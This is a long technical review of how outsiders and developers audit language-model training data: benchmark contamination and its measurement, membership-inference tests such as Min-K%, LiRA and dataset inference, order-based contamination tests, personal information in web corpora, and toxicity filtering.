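The number of copies of a test set in a training corpus means little unless the corpus's size is also known. One copy of MATH's test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies make up 2% of the training text for the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, such as FineWeb, one copy makes up about one token in 10 million, and it would take over 200,000 copies to reach 2%.

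How large the effect of contamination appears also depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues measured both how well their models predicted the text of the MATH solutions and how many problems the models solved. One copy of the test set was enough to bring the prediction error below the level they projected for unlimited training on clean text, yet ten copies barely changed the number of problems solved. The projection extends a curve fitted to very small models, so its exact level is uncertain. The contrast makes sense because a model that has only partly memorised a long solution will predict its words better but still make a mistake somewhere, whereas choosing one of four options requires much less recall.

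Some models were too weak for contamination to raise their scores noticeably. GPT-2 scored 22.9% on MMLU without contamination and 23.1% with the questions and answers in its training data, both below the 25% expected from guessing. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted 100 copies of a translation test for Wolof, a West African language otherwise missing from the corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU.

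GPT-2's scores on several tests peaked at around ten copies of the test data in the pretraining corpus. With more copies the scores fell, in some cases below the score without contamination.

The results on timing seem to conflict. BERT gained up to 17 points when the items were in the first third of the training text and nothing when they were in the last third. In the translation experiments, late exposure left a bigger gain than early exposure. The learning rate may explain some of this difference. BERT's rate fell steadily during training, so late items changed the weights very little. When Magar and Schwartz kept the rate constant, late exposure had more effect. BERT also had much less training than the translation models in which to forget the early items.

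Researchers also disagree about whether memorising test items helps models solve altered versions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the gains from contamination came from memorisation. However, their uncontaminated models also solved almost none of the altered problems, so the models may have been too small to apply anything they learned. The models that Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned had 7 to 9 billion parameters and could already solve many of the problems, which may be why they improved on items they had not seen.

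### Leaks that reappear after fine-tuning

A model may retain traces of a test set even when its scores no longer show that it was trained on it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean versions had about the same scores.

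The researchers then trained both versions further on each benchmark's legitimate training set, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example solutions, or reinforcement learning. The contaminated version moved ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points. A 2-point gap on GSM8K's 1,319 questions could be due to chance for any one model, and the error estimates do not cover variation between training runs. The pattern's recurrence across models and on both benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap.

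Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the contaminated tests. Reinforcement learning also widened it on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which the researchers treated as uncontaminated. They conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembered GSM8K would have an advantage there too. HumanEval is more convincing evidence because its problems are independent of MBPP's.

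Benchmark data leaked during fine-tuning needs less repetition to raise scores than data leaked during pretraining. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that including three copies of six benchmarks in the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Fine-tuning comes late in training, so little new text follows to dilute the exposure. Scores can therefore be inflated even when the pretraining corpus is clean.

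### Comparing matched and unmatched items

Developers rarely train a large model twice, so they look for inflation by comparing scores on benchmark items that match the corpus with scores on items that do not. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and, according to Magar and Schwartz, found a large difference on some benchmarks and a negligible one on others. Bordt and colleagues cite two later examples. Meta estimated that contamination might have added up to 14 points to Llama 3's HellaSwag score and 8 to its PIQA score, while OpenAI concluded that it had very little effect on GPT-4's results.

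This method is still in use. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes language models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, applies a test adapted from Meta's. For a group of *k* items, it calculates

$$Z_k=\frac{\bar X-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where *X̄* is the model's average score on the group, and *μ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ<sub>k</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation expected for a random group of that size. A large value means that the matched items differ from the rest by more than chance would explain.

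Comparing a model's scores on matched and unmatched items does not explain why they differ, and the matched items may be easier. A question that appears on many websites is often a standard one about a familiar subject, and a model can learn that subject from thousands of other pages. Suppose a model would score 80% on the matched half of a benchmark and 65% on the unmatched half without having seen either. None of that 15-point gap would be inflation from contamination. Singh and colleagues' 2024 comparison of matching rules does not separate these two explanations either. One way to separate them is to test a second model whose corpus does not contain the matched items. If it also does better on them, they are probably easier.

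Comparing scores on clean and dirty items can also miss real contamination. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, researchers trained a GPT-2 model on every SQuAD test item with its answer, then grouped the items by their overlap with the corpus. The model scored 9.9 on the group with the least overlap and 10.2 on the group with the most, a difference of only 0.3. An uncontaminated model scored 9.1 and 9.2 on the same groups, so contamination had raised both scores. Because the groups were identical for both models, the overlap figures seem to have come from the corpus before the test items were inserted. A search of the contaminated corpus would have marked every item as dirty, leaving no clean group for comparison.

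Reporting the score on the clean items alone is more useful. The larger model in *HRM-Text* scored 81.1 on 5,904 items that had no overlap with its training data, all from DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The difficulty of the overlapping items does not affect this score, but the corpus could still contain reworded copies of the clean ones.

### Writing new questions

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private imitation of GSM8K. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy for some popular models, including Mistral's, was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Such a drop shows inflation only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

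Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how much rewording can change an item's difficulty. They analysed the answers of 47 public models to original, reworded and newly written items from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. On HellaSwag, even base models that nobody had deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. They therefore subtracted a Llama 2 base model's gap on each benchmark, and tested this correction on Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The corrected gap was 18.7 points after training on the test set and −1.2 after training only on the benchmark's legitimate training set.

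Among the public models, the median corrected gap was zero and 95% of the gaps were below 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. No model moved more than three places when ranked by reworded items instead of the originals.

The study provides better evidence about rankings than about score inflation. Subtracting Llama 2's gap also removes the effect of any contamination that Llama 2 shares with the other models, so the method cannot show whether all the scores are too high. The ranking result also depends on the choice of models, which range from the small Phi-2 to models with over 100 billion parameters. Most differ in ability by far more than contamination could hide, but a 3-point distortion could still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

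Rewording test items also fails to detect contamination if the model trained on reworded items. Xiao and Cheng's method missed models that had trained on the reworded test. These models did worse on the original wording. Newly written items revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points.

### What holds for models in 2026

The 47 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the insertion experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so neither gives a figure for current frontier models. Larger models retain more from each exposure, but developers now also train on far more text, which promotes forgetting. K2-Horizon 32B's corpus of 22 trillion tokens is about 34 times the Chinchilla amount, well beyond the point at which Bordt and colleagues' small model forgot 144 copies. A few copies of a test item in such a corpus probably have little effect on its score. Widespread copies, and leaks in the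 later stages of training, remain a more serious problem.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI checked the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

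Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. A model that works out its own correct fix may fail such a test, while a model that remembers the project's original fix should pass. Contamination could then raise scores most on the items where an uncontaminated model would score lowest, in which case the formula *c*(1 − *a*) would understate the possible inflation.

Tessl, a software company, describes the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, as 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial code, a mixture meant to reduce contamination. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so its scores could be a poor measure of ability even if its answers stayed out of training data.

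### Remedies and the leaks they leave open

Filtering removes the copies that a matching rule finds, along with a lot of other text. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* used n-gram rules to delete supposedly contaminated documents before training GPT-2. Even when a rule removed over 30% of the tokens, scores sometimes stayed about the same. Either most of that text had nothing to do with the tests, or GPT-2 was too weak to benefit from it. Deleting test items takes less work than deleting training text. Kocyigit and colleagues found about 10% of their translation examples already in the corpus and dropped them from the test.

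Private test sets prevent people from reposting the questions, but a model can gain an unfair advantage without ever seeing them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the remedies they survive. Four of their five types occur during training:

| Type | What the model trains on | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, including paraphrases and translations | A copy of the test file | A private test set |
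| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | The published case report behind a medical question | Controlled sources, or items that combine several |
| Temporal | A later report of the outcome | News of a discovery that the item asks the model to predict | Questions about events after training ended |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Word problems that differ only in names and numbers | Altered or regenerated items |

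A private test set addresses only direct leaks. The fifth type occurs when a model obtains answers during the test, for example by finding them online. Searching the training data would not reveal this.

Direct and derivative leaks are harder to separate than the table suggests. Angulo and colleagues call a leak direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, but they also count an item as direct if it is in the corpus in any form. The AIME 2024 problems meet only the second condition, because they came from a published exam. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were also already public. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private test sets also make results harder for outsiders to verify.

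Regenerating a benchmark replaces items before they can spread, but it takes continual work and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the items, and say that this addresses direct, temporal and distributional leaks. The claim about distributional leaks is doubtful, because anyone can use a published generator to make training examples with the same pattern. Angulo and colleagues also suggest a better check, in which the evaluator decides in advance how to alter the items without changing the skill they test, then reports scores on both the original and altered versions.

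Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to write its answer. The benchmark's creators would publish these numbers and another set of intermediate results instead of the question. A model can answer using these, but ordinary training requires the original tokens. Because each model computes different numbers, evaluators would have to translate them from one or more reference models to the model they want to test.

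The design may not hide the questions well. In a typical model, the keys and values in the first layer depend only on each token and its position. Someone with the reference model could compute them for every token in its vocabulary and recover the question by finding the matches. Translating the keys and values between models could also introduce errors that lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

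Disclosure would at least show readers which of these problems an evaluator had considered. Angulo and colleagues propose a form to accompany each score, with four fields:

- results for each subgroup of items
- the testing software and number of attempts
- the controls used against each type of contamination
- whether others can regenerate the items

Two outside coders checked how fully 38 model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations described their controls against contamination. Only 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed about what counted as full reporting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

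Outsiders cannot verify what a developer enters on such a form if the corpus is private. Evaluators can therefore answer "unknown" and are asked why, which separates those who could not check from those who did not try.

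## Inferring from a model what it was trained on

When a developer keeps its corpus private, outsiders have to rely on membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. This is a statistical test of whether the model predicts the text better than it would if it had not been trained on it. The hard part is knowing how well a model should predict a text that was not in its training data.

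### The main signals

Most tests start from the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, the model's loss is

$$L_M(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_M(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training reduces a model's loss on the training text, so a low loss is a sign that a document was in the training data. But a model also has a low loss on predictable text, such as a list of the months, and may have a high loss on a training document full of unusual names.

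One correction is to subtract the loss of a reference model, ideally one trained on similar data without the text:

$$L_M(x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the text is simply easy, both models will predict it well and the difference will be small. A clearly negative difference means that the target model predicts the text better than the reference model does.

Min-K% needs no second model. It looks only at the *K*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, here called *m<sub>K</sub>*(*x*), and averages their log-probabilities:

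$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|m_K(x)|}\sum_{x_t\in m_K(x)}\log p_M(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives a low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.5 and two with a probability of 0.01. If training on the text raises the two low probabilities to 0.04, the average log-probability of all ten tokens rises only from −1.48 to −1.20, but Min-20%, the average for the least likely 20% of tokens, rises from −4.61 to −3.22. A variant, Min-K%++, also adjusts each log-probability for the mean and spread of the model's predictions at that point in the text.

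### Why a good ranking can produce bad accusations

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

A claim about a single document requires a threshold, and the share of members the test catches at a low false alarm rate then matters more than the AUC. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a score with an AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of members at a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members.

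The share of flagged documents that really are members also depends on how common members were to begin with. If that share is π, and the test flags a fraction *t* of members and *f* of non-members, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here is what the same test would do with 100,000 documents:

| Members among the documents | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
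| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In the first row, more than 99% of accusations would be wrong. The third row looks better partly because it starts from a 50% probability, so random guesses would already be right half the time. An old, popular web page may have a starting probability much higher than 50%, since developers crawl so much of the web, but then most of the confidence comes from that background knowledge rather than the test.

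### Tests that detected dates

To measure error rates, researchers need texts whose membership they already know, so they depend on open corpora. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, whose makers also set aside a test portion. Texts in the training portion are members, and those in the test portion are non-members of the same kind and period.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used this split to try five tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On the full Pile, the best AUC for the largest model was 0.558, from a test that uses a reference model. On the seven sources examined separately, no test exceeded 0.6 except on GitHub code, where the best result was about 0.72. Scores tended to be higher for larger models and lower for models trained on deduplicated data.

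Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7. Many of them had taken as members texts written before a model's training cutoff and as non-members texts written afterwards. Duan and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with articles created from August 2023 onwards as the non-members. For the 12-billion-parameter model, every test appeared to improve:

| Test | AUC, non-members from the same period | AUC, later non-members |
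|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model and the members were of the same kind as before, so the tests had not become better at detecting training text. Newer articles are harder for the model to predict because they mention people and events absent from its training data.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) took WikiMIA, a test set that divides Wikipedia articles by date, and replaced its supposed members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out portion, which the Pythia models had never trained on. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7, which means it was labelling unseen text as training data because the text was old.

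*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes simple classifiers that reliably tell members from non-members in published test sets. They use only the topic and wording of the texts and never query the model. A high score on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a method detects membership.

Removing text that overlaps with the training data gives cleaner non-members, but it also makes them easier to distinguish from members, as selecting them by date does. When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792.

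### Tests with thousands of reference models

The poor results could have meant that the tests were too simple. A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. These show what loss to expect in each case. The score is the ratio

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p\big(L_M(x)\mid x\text{ in the training data}\big)}{p\big(L_M(x)\mid x\text{ not in the training data}\big)}$$

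A value of 1 means that the evidence favours neither answer. The method accounts for how difficult each text is, but it takes a lot of compute because someone has to train all the reference models.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested a membership inference attack by training over 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4. The attack worked better than guessing, but when models saw each text once and trained on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between.

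Repeating the training data made more difference. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on a dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. The same design gave 0.744 when trained twice on half of that dataset, for the same total number of tokens. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes through its data. Developers who repeat their best sources therefore make those sources easier to detect.

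Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently labelled as members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, a modest improvement on the roughly 500 expected from random selection, since half the candidates in the experiment were members. If only one candidate in 20 had been a member, about 12% of the texts above the same cut-off would have been members.

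### One document in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues' experiment is the best recent measurement, because they controlled which documents the model was trained on. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, and inserted their own documents. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and how well the model already predicted them, then randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI had released a model from the original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages. That model served as a nearly perfect reference, which nobody investigating a commercial model would have.

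The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. Training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly leaves a trace. But the gain varied so much between documents that it was seldom enough to identify a particular inserted document.

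| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None, using loss alone | 0.519 | – |
| The published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The near-identical original | 0.767 | 13 |

Min-K% reached 0.527, and the best test without a reference model reached 0.566. New methods of this kind continue to appear, including one in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026). They need to be tested on whether they can separate texts of equal difficulty, since most older scores lose nearly all their power when difficulty is controlled for.

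Some documents are easier to detect than others. Dividing each score by an estimate of its random error raised the share of members detected, at 1% false positives, from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%. Even without the error adjustment, separate thresholds detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. These gains require a very good reference model and a supply of similar documents that the audited model was definitely not trained on.

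Text is also easier to detect when the training data contains more copies of it, as happens when it appears on many websites. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The groups with several copies contained only about 100 pairs each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is clear.

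The signal faded as training continued. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end. Banaei and colleagues inserted all the documents during the final stage, after 4 trillion tokens of earlier training, and placed each one at the start of a training window, which may have made detection easier. A page seen once near the start of pretraining could well leave a weaker signal. The study tested only one small model, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

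### Pooling evidence from many documents

Evidence too weak to identify one document can still identify a collection. If members' scores exceed those of matched non-members by *d* standard deviations on average, the difference becomes clearer as the number of pairs grows, because random errors partly cancel. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a one-sided test needs about

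$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.49}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs. In the OLMo 2 experiment *d* was 0.71 with the best reference model, which gives the 13 pairs in the table. Halving *d* would quadruple the number.

Maini and colleagues designed a method for this, called dataset inference, with disputes over copyright in mind. Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained on their published chapters and still has unpublished drafts of the same kind. The test then has four steps:

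- A neutral party divides both the published and the unpublished passages into two halves.
- It runs 52 membership tests on the first halves. Many are variations on the ones described above.
- It fits a linear model that learns which of these tests best distinguish published from unpublished passages.
- It applies that model to the second halves and checks whether the published passages score significantly more like training data.

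Keeping the halves separate stops the method from treating chance patterns in the first half as evidence. The method learns which tests to use because no single test worked on all kinds of text.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on 20 parts of the Pile with Pythia models. Given 1,000 passages each of training text and held-out text, it distinguished the two in every part at a significance threshold of 0.1, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts. It gave no false alarms when both sets were held-out text. A threshold of 0.1 would be too lenient for an accusation, since it allows one false alarm in ten cases, but many of the p-values were far below it.

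The method's weak point is the comparison set. The two sides must differ only in whether the model could have trained on them, but published chapters may differ from discarded drafts in other ways. For example, an editor has polished them, and reviewers may have quoted them online. Banaei and colleagues found that training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other scientific papers, and that this gain was larger than the extra gain from seeing a particular paper. When they compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not fix this, because the error is the same for all of them.

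Dataset inference normally requires the model's loss or token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Two studies propose methods that need neither. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect dataset and measuring how much its answers change on the rest. They change more if the model had already trained on the dataset. This method works only if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's ordinary outputs, but its method can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the dataset.

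### Does the model prefer the published order?

Benchmarks allow a neater comparison because their questions can serve as their own control. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary. A model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, whereas a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

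The simplest version calculates the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in *m* random orders. If *b* of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

With 99 random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Reaching one in a million would require about a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster version. It divides the benchmark into sections, shuffles the questions within each section, and compares the model's log-probability for the published order with the average for the shuffled orders. A t-test then checks whether the published order is more probable across the sections.

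The test's main advantage is that it controls false positives. If the order is arbitrary and the model never saw the benchmark, a threshold of 1% will produce a false positive about 1% of the time, whatever the difficulty or topic of the questions.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. Their contamination test detected all seven sets they had included at least ten times and none of the three they had included once. In a further experiment, detection became fairly reliable at around four copies. They also tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on well-known benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, but they ran 31 such comparisons, so there was about a 3% chance of getting at least one value that low by luck.

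A negative result is weak evidence that a benchmark did not leak. The test looks for copies of the benchmark file in its original order, and such a copy probably put most of GSM8K into the May 2025 web crawl. The test would miss a shuffled file, a paraphrase, or questions scattered over hundreds of quiz pages, as MMLU's seem to be.

A positive result can be wrong if the published order is not arbitrary. Xu and colleagues applied the test to models that answer questions about medical images. One model seemed to assign a higher probability to the published order of PathVQA than to shuffled orders (p = 0.002). But so did BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that could not plausibly have trained on those questions. PathVQA groups questions by the slide they refer to, so neighbouring questions help a model predict each other. The difference disappeared when the researchers started from an arbitrary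 order. On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five models they tested assigned a higher probability to the published order while BLIP-2 did not, which is much better evidence of exposure. Benchmark creators could remove the ambiguity by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

### What outsiders can prove about a closed model

The tests need different kinds of access, and they support different claims:

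| Test | What the investigator needs | What a positive result can support |
|---|---|---|
| A single document | Token probabilities, a very similar model that did not see the document, and matched non-members | Usually only a suspicion |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities or a substitute, and private text that matches the suspect text | The model trained on at least part of the collection |
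| Test order | Probabilities for long passages, and a benchmark with an arbitrary order | The model saw the benchmark in its published order |

The test in the first row is close to hopeless for a closed model, because outsiders cannot train a good reference model without knowing the corpus and the training method. The other two tests are more practical, but the developer or a court may have to grant access to the model's probabilities. Maini and colleagues suggest giving that access to a trusted third party rather than to the author making the complaint.

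None of the three tests can prove that a text was absent from the training data. A failed test may mean that the developer never used the text, used it only once, leaving too faint a trace, or used a version too different for the test to detect. A developer that outsiders trust could settle the question by searching its own corpus.

### When a text counts as a member

So far, researchers have treated lookup results as correct when judging model-based tests. But a model can learn a text that is absent from the training data under the lookup's matching rule. Liu and colleagues showed this by deleting memorised sequences from the training data and retraining the model.

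In a random sample of the sequences that the new model could still complete, every one had near-copies in the training data. A changed character or an extra space was enough to get a copy past the filter, but the model could still learn the passage from it.

Someone could deliberately hide a text from an n-gram search. Liu and colleagues made many copies of a recent post about language models and replaced half the tokens in each copy with random ones. Each copy looked like nonsense, but the surviving tokens differed from copy to copy. A model with only half a billion parameters could recite the original after fine-tuning on these copies. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked for many models, because it changes how the text divides into tokens.

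N-gram lookup is an imperfect source of ground truth for membership tests. Suppose a researcher counts a text as a member only if it shares a run of 50 tokens with the corpus, and this rule labels a text with several near-copies in the corpus as a non-member. A test that flags the text has detected real exposure, but the researcher will record a false positive. Shorter n-grams create the opposite problem. Held-out Wikipedia passages share over 30% of their seven-word runs with the Pile, so a rule that required only one such match would count nearly all of them as members. A membership test's published error rate therefore depends partly on the rule used to label the texts.

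Model-based tests can also be stricter than their users would want. Duan and colleagues took texts that Pythia had trained on and replaced one token in each with a random one. The loss test flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of real non-members. The random token raised the loss enough to outweigh the model's familiarity with the rest of the text. Someone worried about a leaked medical letter would still want to detect a copy with one wrong word.

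Banaei and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by defining members as the documents they inserted. They searched the earlier training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidates. Some looser copies may remain, which could make an inserted document less novel to the model. But a coin toss decided which document in each pair to insert, so such copies would not systematically favour either group. Only people who can train the model themselves can use this solution.

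The dispute also affects how to interpret a chatbot's recitation of a long passage. If the passage is too distinctive to guess, the developer almost certainly trained the chatbot on it in some form. The source could have been the author's own website, a pirated copy or a set of overlapping quotations, and the recitation does not show which.

### Personal information in the corpora

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of personal information. To estimate how much, Elazar and colleagues used WIMBD to search for strings that looked like email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand. The percentages below are the share of those matches that were genuine.

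| Corpus | Email addresses | Genuine | Phone numbers | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million | 99% | 19.7 million | 92% |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100% | 70.2 million | 94% |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43% | 38 million | 65% |
| mC4-en | 201 million | 92% | 4 billion | 66% |

The email estimates for C4 and RedPajama are the most reliable, since almost every match was an email address. The estimate for the Pile is much less certain. IP addresses are harder to recognise because version numbers and other strings of digits can look like them. Only 30% to 56% of the IP address matches in these four corpora were genuine.

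These percentages measure precision, the share of matches that are correct. Recall, the share of all the email addresses in the corpus that the search found, is unknown. A simple pattern search misses addresses written like "jane at example dot com" to avoid spam. Names, home addresses and descriptions of illnesses have no fixed form, so these searches do not cover them.

The totals count occurrences rather than people. One person's email address may be on thousands of pages, and many addresses belong to companies. RedPajama has over four times as many email addresses as C4 but nearly eight times as many tokens, so addresses are rarer there, at about one per 34,000 tokens compared with one per 20,000.

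### Presence, inference and extraction

An address can be present in a corpus without anyone being able to infer this from the model, and an outsider may be able to infer it without getting the model to produce the address. These are different risks:

- **Presence** means that the text is in the corpus. Anyone with a copy of the corpus or a search tool can find it, whatever the model learned.
- **Inference** means that someone who already has the text can use the model to judge whether it was in the training data.
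- **Extraction** means that someone can get the model to generate the text, perhaps by giving it the opening words.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether training texts identified by membership inference could also be extracted from the model. They took the 713 texts that their attack had identified correctly and with the most confidence, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model's loss could therefore help identify training texts that the model would almost never have reproduced.

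A single email address is a poor target for membership inference because it contains so little text. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of scientific papers, even their near-perfect reference model gave an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096 tokens. A long forum post is easier to test, particularly if other sites have copied it. The person running the test must already have the post, so the test reveals only that it was in the training data. That matters little if the training data covers the whole web, but much more if it is a narrow collection, such as messages from the patients of one clinic, because membership would then reveal that the writer was a patient.

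Turning a pretrained model into an assistant does not remove these traces. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through all the later training stages used for OLMo 2. Afterward, 89% of the average difference between inserted documents and their partners remained, although it was somewhat harder to tell which individual documents the model had seen.

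## Toxic text: how it is detected, how much there is and what filtering does

Toxic text has no fixed form that software can search for, unlike an email address. The label covers slurs, abuse aimed at a person or group, sexual content and instructions for causing harm, such as a guide to fraud. People who discuss any of these use much the same words, so software can flag a history of race riots, a clinic's page on eating disorders or a news report that quotes a threat, although most developers would want to keep all three.

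### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest detector is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term. Dodge and colleagues note that C4's list was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

Word lists match words regardless of their meaning. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested two lists on web sentences that name people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The five most common matches for a list of hate-speech terms included "married to" and "of white". The five most common matches for C4's list included "dick", probably because some of the people were called Dick. Word lists also miss abuse in ordinary words, such as innuendo, and don't account for who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white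 one.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise an insult that contains no word on a blocklist. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from the company Jigsaw, learned from comments on online forums. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, warn that it flags some neutral text and reflects its annotators' values. Classifiers that judge one sentence at a time, without context, can also mistake a line of dialogue or a quotation in a court report for abuse.

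The user also has to choose a threshold, and Perspective's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Longpre and colleagues tried several thresholds on a version of C4 without the word-list filter. Text that scored above 0.9 made up 5% of the data, and text that scored above 0.3 made up 39%. Two auditors who follow the documentation could therefore report very different amounts of toxic text for the same corpus and classifier.

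Newer detectors use a language model to classify pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to label each page as safe, topical or toxic for five kinds of harm. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | Promotion of racial hatred |
| Ideological harm | A study of conspiracy theories | Health disinformation |
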